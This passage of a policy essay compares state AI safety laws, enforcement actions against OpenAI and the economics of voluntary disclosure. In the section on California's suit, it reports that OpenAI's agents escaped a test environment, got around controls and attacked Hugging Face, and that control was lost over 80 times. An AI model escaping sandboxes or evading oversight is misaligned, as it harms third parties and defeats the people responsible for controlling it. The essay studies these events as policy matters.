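| Model weight security | Companies describe how they protect unreleased weights; redactions allowed | As in California, but described in detail | As in California, from 2028 | Adequate cybersecurity required for models with systemic risk; no duty to publish details |
| Whistleblowing | Retaliation banned; large developers need an anonymous channel | Not covered by this act | As in California, from 2027 | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
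| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

#### Outside checks

Legislators dropped outside audits almost as readily as companies did. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft of California's bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. New York's final act left out third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of California's law to technology industry lobbying.

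Companies must disclose more about outside testing than before. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, all three states require it to summarise its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A developer that used no such evaluators would have to say so publicly, whereas a company could leave the subject out of its Seoul framework altogether.

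Redactions are also easier to spot than skipped items. A company may remove information to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must normally describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, and keep the full version for five years. When a company skipped an item in a voluntary report, readers usually could not tell whether it had nothing to report or did not want to share the information.

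Without audits, California depends more on employees to expose false statements. But SB 53 itself protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

#### Incidents

The incident rules set a firm deadline for reporting, a subject on which the Hiroshima reports contain some of their vaguest answers. The public will see little of the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws and plan to publish only anonymised yearly summaries. California's first summary is due by January 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

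The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is injured or killed, so a company could lose control of a model several times a month without having to report it. The definition includes any harm on a catastrophic scale. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

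### Cases so far

State authorities and outside groups have accused OpenAI of violating these laws and older ones. Published accounts of the three cases below report allegations and denials, but no fine and no court finding that OpenAI broke the law.

#### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. A watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case could set a precedent and expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

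A watchdog group could have made the same complaint about the Seoul commitments a year earlier, but it could only have hoped to embarrass the company. The group still can't sue under SB 53, so it depends on the attorney general to take up the case.

#### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving the public about ChatGPT. According to PPC Land (2026), the ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

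Much of the Florida case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, so it is only loosely connected to promises about frontier risk. It is relevant mainly because it shows that a state can challenge a company's safety claims without having passed a law on frontier AI.

#### California's suit

California's case is much closer to the voluntary commitments. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attorney general announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November.

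The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains both facts OpenAI has acknowledged and accusations the state has yet to prove.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's models got around controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems | Acknowledged by OpenAI in an August report |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | An admission to investigators, according to the complaint |
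| It had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly | Alleged |
| It misled the public about its monitoring and secure test environments | Alleged |
| It broke its own internal policies | Alleged |
| It obstructed the investigation | Alleged; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack.

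If the complaint is right about the two totals, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of the incidents it acknowledged to investigators. This is one of the few cases where outsiders can compare what a company volunteered with what it told an authority that could demand answers. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and the attorney general says OpenAI refused to provide details of them all.

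The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. That choice fits the remedy the attorney general wants, which is a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Relying on the older laws also avoids an argument over whether the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody appears to have died or been injured, so the attack would probably qualify only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

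In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had previously opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards". The request is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted more scrutiny for its own sake, because the company was under heavy criticism at the time and a stricter law would also bind its competitors.

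### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking its own framework, every specific promise in that framework is a legal risk. Larkfield could promise to halt development if a model passes a certain test, or it could promise only to "consider appropriate measures", which would give an attorney general little to enforce. Since none of the three states requires a promise to halt, Larkfield's lawyers would have good reason to advise against making one.

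#### Frameworks before and after SB 53

The timing of companies' revisions only partly supports this objection. A month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but Google DeepMind and OpenAI had qualified their promises before California passed the law. Both companies could have anticipated the law, since a legislator had proposed the bill in January 2025. But competition is a simpler explanation, and it is the one Anthropic gave.

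Meta's April 2026 revision made its framework easier to check even though SB 53 was already in force, which suggests that liability does not always discourage detail. Anthropic's revision also strengthened its promises on reporting. Liability may therefore discourage promises to stop more than promises to disclose.

Companies can also avoid the problem by keeping two documents. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This makes it harder to blame SB 53 for the weaker promise to pause, because that promise was in the voluntary document. However, the separation could be an effect of liability, since it lets a company put its more ambitious promises where breaking them is less likely to lead to a penalty.

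The law still partly covers promises made in a second document. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies wherever a developer makes them, and so does deception law. But a company that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind has not necessarily lied, so a ban on false statements covers broken promises much less well than a duty to comply with a framework does.

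A proper test would use the same criteria to compare the same companies' frameworks before and after the law. SaferAI's scores from late 2025 would make a good baseline, but the Future of Life Institute's 2026 grades cannot be the second measurement because its reviewers did not apply a fixed weighting.

#### Whether minimum contents prevent this

Supporters of the laws can reply that a company can't avoid liability by dropping a subject, because it must cover all ten required subjects. This is a good answer to the problem of missing items, since a large developer that omitted thresholds or the security of model weights from its California framework would be breaking the law.

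Turning safety promises into legal duties does much less to fix their vagueness. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 noted that the bill did not prescribe "any particular standards" for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment with them.

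The earlier California draft with the audit requirement would also have made companies describe their testing procedures "in specific detail". Legislators replaced this with the list of ten subjects and the looser duty to describe an approach.

New York's requirement for detail should be a better test of the supporters' reply. In California, xAI's single sentence about "appropriate information security standards" might pass as a description of its approach, though not a very convincing one. It would be much harder to argue that the sentence describes in detail how xAI secures its model weights. Only the attorney general can sue under the New York act, so enforcement will depend on that office's willingness to bring such a case.

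Companies can also change their promises, but in all three states a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The laws do not require the reasons to be good. A company that expects to break a promise can therefore remove it first, as long as it publishes the change, which the White House commitments did not require.

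## What can be inferred from a claimed or missing item

The new state laws apply only to the largest developers and mainly to catastrophic risks. For everything else, readers have to decide whether to believe a company's claims and what to infer from the items it skipped. Voluntary AI reports rarely meet the conditions of a theory economists developed in 1981, which concludes that anyone who could prove something good and doesn't must have something bad to hide.

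### Why silence should be bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. The seller can label the box with the number or leave it blank, but cannot lie, because a buyer can count the apples afterwards at no cost.

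Suppose that boxes of every size are equally common and that buyers pay for 50 apples, the average, when a box has no label.

1. Every seller with more than 50 apples gains by labelling the box.
2. Only boxes with 50 or fewer remain blank, so buyers learn to expect about 25 apples in a blank box.
3. Sellers with 26 to 50 apples now gain by labelling theirs.
4. The same thing happens again at 25, at 12 and so on, until only empty boxes have no label.

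Vague labels fail for the same reason. If a seller writes "at least six apples" on a label, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven.

In the general proof, a seller can always state the exact quality and receive the price buyers would pay for it, so a seller who chooses a vaguer statement must earn at least as much from it. If a good seller and a bad one made the same vague statement, buyers would pay a price between what the two qualities are worth, and the good seller would have earned more by being exact. Sellers of different quality therefore never make the same statement. This holds even for a monopolist whose customers buy from it only once, so it does not depend on competition or reputation.

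Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer assumes anything missing is unfavourable, so the salesman does best by reporting everything.

If AI developers always reported the commitments they had met, nobody would need to require reporting. Larkfield, a fictional developer, would name its outside testers if it had any, so readers could infer from a blank answer that it had none.

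### Where the argument fails

#### Disclosure has a cost

Grossman warned that the result does not hold when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" in drawing policy conclusions from it. Suppose proving a label costs the seller the value of ten apples. A seller with 15 apples would keep only five apples' worth after labelling the box. Sellers with fewer than about 20 apples do better by staying silent, and a blank box holds about ten on average. If the cost rises to 25 apples, sellers with up to 50 stay silent. If the cost rises to 50 apples, nobody labels anything, and a blank box is an average box.

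Describing how a company defends its model weights takes staff time and could help a thief or competitor, while naming its auditor takes almost no time and reveals almost nothing they could use. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of a missing auditor than of missing defenses.

#### Readers do not know what there is to report

In Milgrom's main model, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but readers of AI reports usually can't. If Larkfield publishes no result on whether its model can copy itself to other computers, it may have disliked the result or never run the test. If readers excuse companies for not testing, a company with a bad result can easily pass as one that never tested, and companies also have a reason not to test.

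Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer's best guess is that the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. A company with 40 mixed test results and room for ten in its summary would publish the best ten. A sensible reader would assume that the other 30 were no better than these, but would not know how bad they were.

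#### Nobody can check the claim

Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone with scales can check, with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Buyers should treat a claim the seller won't guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. By that standard, many of the general answers in the Hiroshima reports are equivalent to no answer.

When quality is too hard to verify, a seller can offer a warranty against something easy to observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers then have reason to suspect any seller who offers less than full cover. A bug bounty is the nearest equivalent in the voluntary AI frameworks, because the company pays when an outsider finds a flaw. Warranties would work less well for the catastrophic risks in the Seoul commitments, since no company could pay for the damage.

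#### Readers are too trusting

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment testing the theory, in which senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and they did so more often than the theory predicts, which is only in the worst cases. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information. The amount senders withheld was closely related to the reactions they expected from receivers, and on average their expectations were correct.

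In a simple game, receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. People reading AI reports usually don't get it either. A regulator or journalist may be more suspicious than the game's participants, but even they seldom learn what a silent company was doing. California's complaint against OpenAI is a rare exception.

A column on VoxEU, an economic policy website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a company's silence means. The OECD could easily do this by marking overdue reports and listing, beside each company's answers, the comparable companies that answered in more detail.

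### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 200 companies have a certain safety practice. Of those 100, 80 say so in their reports. The 100 companies without the practice never claim it.

Of the 120 companies that didn't mention the practice, 20 have it and 100 don't. A company that didn't mention it therefore has a 17% chance of having it, down from the 50% a reader would have estimated before reading the reports. Silence is evidence that a company lacks the practice, but it is far from proof.

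If only 30 of the 100 companies with the practice disclose it, which may be realistic for security, then 70 of the 170 silent companies have the practice. A reader who took silence as a sign of neglect would be wrong about 41% of the time. The low scores for model weight security under the White House commitments are therefore weaker evidence of poor practice than equally low scores on an item that companies could safely disclose.

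False claims make a claim weaker evidence that a company has the practice. If 80 companies with the practice claim it, and 30 of the 100 without it also do, then 80 of the 110 claims are true, or 73%. If outside checks cut the false claims to five, 94% of claims are true.

| Companies with the practice that disclose it | Companies without it that claim it | Probability that a claim is true | Probability that a silent company has the practice |
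|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| 80% | 30% | 73% | 22% |
| 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, companies are equally likely to claim the practice whether or not they have it, so the reports provide no evidence of which companies have it. A report is informative only if companies with the practice claim it at a different rate from companies without it. A framework that persuades more companies to fill in a form does not widen that gap if the extra answers come equally from both groups.

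A claim is also more likely to be true when the practice is common. If 80% of the companies that have a practice disclose it and 5% of the others falsely claim it, a claim is 64% likely to be true when 10% of companies have the practice, and 94% likely when half do. A claim about an unusual practice, such as letting outside evaluators publish whatever they find, therefore needs more proof than a claim about one that nearly every company has.

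Nobody knows the true rates for any of the AI frameworks, so the example cannot give a probability for a real company, but it can be used to compare companies. If a company that discloses 95% of its practices skipped this item, the probability that it had the practice would be about 5%. If the company disclosed only 20%, the probability would be 44%. A blank in an otherwise detailed report is therefore stronger evidence that the company lacks the practice than the same blank in a report with many blanks, even though the second report is worse.

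### Reasons for silence

A company may not report a practice because it doesn't have it, but some companies that do have the practice also have reasons not to report it. Six explanations account for most omissions.

| Reason | Where it is most plausible | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | Items that would be cheap to report and would look good | The company stays vague when someone asks directly, or an auditor with full access finds no sign of the practice |
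| Irrelevance | Companies that don't build the kind of system in question | The company's products, or one sentence of explanation |
| Secrecy | Details of security measures and unreleased models | The company confirms that the practice exists and gives the details to an auditor or regulator in confidence |
| Legal risk | Specific promises and past incidents | Wording becomes vaguer after a new law or lawsuit, but only at the companies it affects |
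| Cost | Items that would need new tests or measurements | More companies answer once the form is simpler |
| Lack of staff | Small firms | The company files late or skips items on every subject, then improves after hiring someone |

Cost and lack of staff are weak excuses for the largest developers, since a tiny consultancy filed its Hiroshima report on time and Amazon did not. Both explanations are more convincing for small firms, and it rarely matters which one applies, because a shorter form would help in either case.

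Of the possible reasons for a missing item, irrelevance is the easiest to check and the easiest for a company to explain, so a blank with no explanation is less likely to mean that the item was irrelevant. For many of the "not applicable" answers in the Hiroshima reports, the reason was clear from the company's products.

Secrecy can justify leaving out details, but seldom the whole item. A company can say that it has a programme against insider threats, as Anthropic did, without describing how it works. It can also let an auditor see the programme and confirm publicly only that it exists. If a company refuses both a one-line statement and a confidential check, secrecy no longer justifies the omission.

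A company that fears legal penalties for broken promises has reason to make fewer of them. But Grossman pointed out that a seller who fears a lawsuit over an omission may disclose "an enormous amount of information", much of it irrelevant. Important facts then become harder to find, which is a problem for the reader Milgrom described, who can take in only a few of them. A company with both fears may publish a long report with very few promises.

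To tell legal caution from a real change in practice, researchers would need to compare companies that a law covers with similar companies it doesn't cover, before and after it took effect. New York's and Illinois's laws apply to much the same developers as California's, so the better comparison group would probably be developers below the revenue threshold. But those developers are smaller and might have changed their reports for other reasons.

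Asking a company directly can reveal much more than a missing item does. In the White House study, Meta and Inflection each had an item with no published evidence. Meta's reply to outsiders suggested that it had no such practice, while Inflection's reply, if true, suggested that it had one it hadn't reported.

Without such an answer, the best guide to what an omission means is probably how easy and flattering the disclosure would have been. If a large developer doesn't mention an independent auditor who is free to publish, it most likely has none, since it would have every reason to mention one.

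### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Other industries have had voluntary schemes long enough for researchers to compare what companies signed with what they did. The best-known example is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association set up in 1989. Public opinion of the industry was falling, especially after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable view fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

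The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. These specified what companies should do but set no targets for the results. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the assessment, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No third party had to check it. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

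American law requires factories to report their emissions of listed toxic chemicals to the government, and nobody studying AI companies has comparable data. King and Lenox took the figures for 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production. Their sample covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

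Participants were larger and better known than other companies, and dirtier than others in the same industry. After 1990, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-participants. This difference was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that analysis had limited statistical power because it relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. The study's best-supported conclusion is that taking part did not make companies improve faster.

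It is less certain that dirty companies joined to hide. Every member of the trade association had to adopt the programme, and many had presumably joined the association long before it existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join later or that clean ones were leaving. They also acknowledged that participants might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look worse.

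The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same rate as before. King and Lenox cautiously suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme did some good, mainly by prompting improvements at companies that had never joined.

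The theoretical explanation is that membership in a shared program makes companies harder to tell apart. If each company responded to public pressure in its own way, outsiders could learn something from the differences, but in a shared program a poor performer can point to its membership. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three related problems: bad companies may join for cover, members may stop making an effort once they have joined, and companies may leave the work to others because the whole industry benefits from a better reputation.

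### Selective environmental reports

A study of environmental reports bears more directly on skipped items than Responsible Care does. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel examined 4,750 listed companies with headquarters in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007 to see whether they reported their minor environmental impacts and left out the serious ones.

The measure of selective disclosure is the share of pollution types that a company reports, minus the share of its environmental damage that those types cause. For example, a railway company causes 27 kinds of pollution and publishes figures for 22 of them, or 81%, but those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage. The difference, 0.30, means that the company looks more open than it is. A positive score means that a company favours its less harmful items when it reports, and a negative score means the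 reverse.

Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective. A drop of one standard deviation in environmental performance was associated with a drop of about 0.10 in the selectivity score, or nearly half a standard deviation. This link was stronger in countries with more environmental groups and stronger civil liberties, although neither factor had a clear effect on companies in general. Companies listed on a foreign stock exchange were also less selective, averaging a score of -0.106 compared with -0.051 for the rest.

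Marquis and Toffel's explanation is that heavy polluters attract more scrutiny and so have more to fear from getting caught. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016), Marquis, Toffel and Zhou summarise the final version of the study and draw the same conclusion.

Both of those averages are below zero, so the typical company in either group reported a larger share of its damage than of its indicators. The study is therefore poor evidence that most companies were greenwashing (giving a falsely favourable picture of their environmental record). The low averages may partly result from the measure, because a steel or cement company can get a low score by publishing only its greenhouse gas figure. A company that publishes nothing scores zero, the same as one that publishes everything, though excluding companies that published nothing made little difference to the results.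 The damage figures are also estimates, based largely on each company's revenue from different industries.

Even so, weighting items by importance would improve on most counts of skipped items in AI. A company that answers 36 of the 39 Hiroshima questions has a response rate of 92%, whether the missing three concern education projects or outside testing. Researchers have estimates of the damage from a tonne of ammonia, but they have no agreed way to measure how much more an outside test matters than a bug bounty, so the weights would be hard to set.

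### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies today have much in common with the chemical industry of 1989. Nash observes that trade associations' environmental codes appeared in industries that the public and government considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The public judged chemical companies as a group, so one company's accident hurt the others. AI developers have a similar interest in one another's conduct, and their frameworks also rely on self-assessment and mostly prescribe procedures rather than results.

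The evidence is mixed on which companies join voluntary programs. Responsible Care attracted the dirtier companies, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two best-rated safety frameworks, have signed more of the recent AI pledges than their rivals. But these findings are hard to compare, because the ratings assess documents and King and Lenox's study of the chemical industry measured emissions. If King and Lenox had scored companies' environmental policies instead, they might have rated the participants highly.

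The biggest difference is the lack of independent data. King and Lenox wrote that in many industries an investigation like theirs "would be almost impossible", and AI is one of them for now. No public register records how often each developer's models evade controls or help someone plan an attack. The most serious harms are also rare, so even a good register would take years to show whether signatories were safer. And almost every leading Western developer has signed something, so there are few comparable non-signatories.

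The nuclear industry is in some ways a closer match, because it too has a small number of companies whose worst accidents would be catastrophic. King and Lenox reviewed earlier research on its self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and concluded that the institute may have succeeded because a regulator backed it. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a member to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators also faced little economic competition, whereas AI developers face a great deal, which Anthropic gave as its reason for weakening its promise to pause. The nuclear model would therefore probably need an even stronger regulator to work in AI.

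In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said that effective schemes share three features: pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, impartial checks (often by third parties), and somewhere to negotiate new rules. The Hiroshima process has the third, since the OECD consulted companies and revised its form, but much less of the first two.

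### The case for voluntary reporting

Supporters can still make a good case for voluntary reporting without assuming that every company tells the truth.

Reports can spread good practice. The chemical association held thousands of meetings where members could compare methods, and each of its codes set out about 15 practices that a less experienced company could copy. An AI developer writing its first safety framework can borrow from the dozen already published. But companies have been slow to do so, and SaferAI scored all of them well below what they could have earned by copying the best practices others had published. Small firms probably benefit most, because they lack specialists who could develop a testing procedure from scratch.

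Voluntary schemes also establish what people can reasonably expect. Once several companies publish the results of their safety tests, the others have to explain why they don't. Marquis and Toffel's findings on foreign listings support this, because companies exposed to stricter norms of financial openness were also less selective in their environmental reporting. The companies that chose to list abroad may have been more open to begin with, so the norms may not fully explain the difference. A norm also depends on someone noticing when a company breaks it, and environmental groups had been scrutinising polluters for decades before that study.

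The strongest argument for voluntary reports is that they prepare the way for law. California and New York built their statutes on frameworks that companies had already published, which gave legislators a list of workable subjects and made it hard for companies to claim that writing one was impossible. Legislators starting from nothing would have taken longer and might well have asked for the wrong things. Auditors, journalists and courts can also compare specific published promises with the facts later, even if nobody checked those promises at the time.

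Critics reply that a voluntary scheme can also delay regulation by making an industry look responsible. The chemical association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful government regulation, and it remained committed to preventing outside intervention. AI companies have similar interests, and several have lobbied against laws on the same subjects as their pledges. Voluntary frameworks did not prevent legislation in California and New York, but they may have influenced its content, since the state laws still let each company set its own thresholds.
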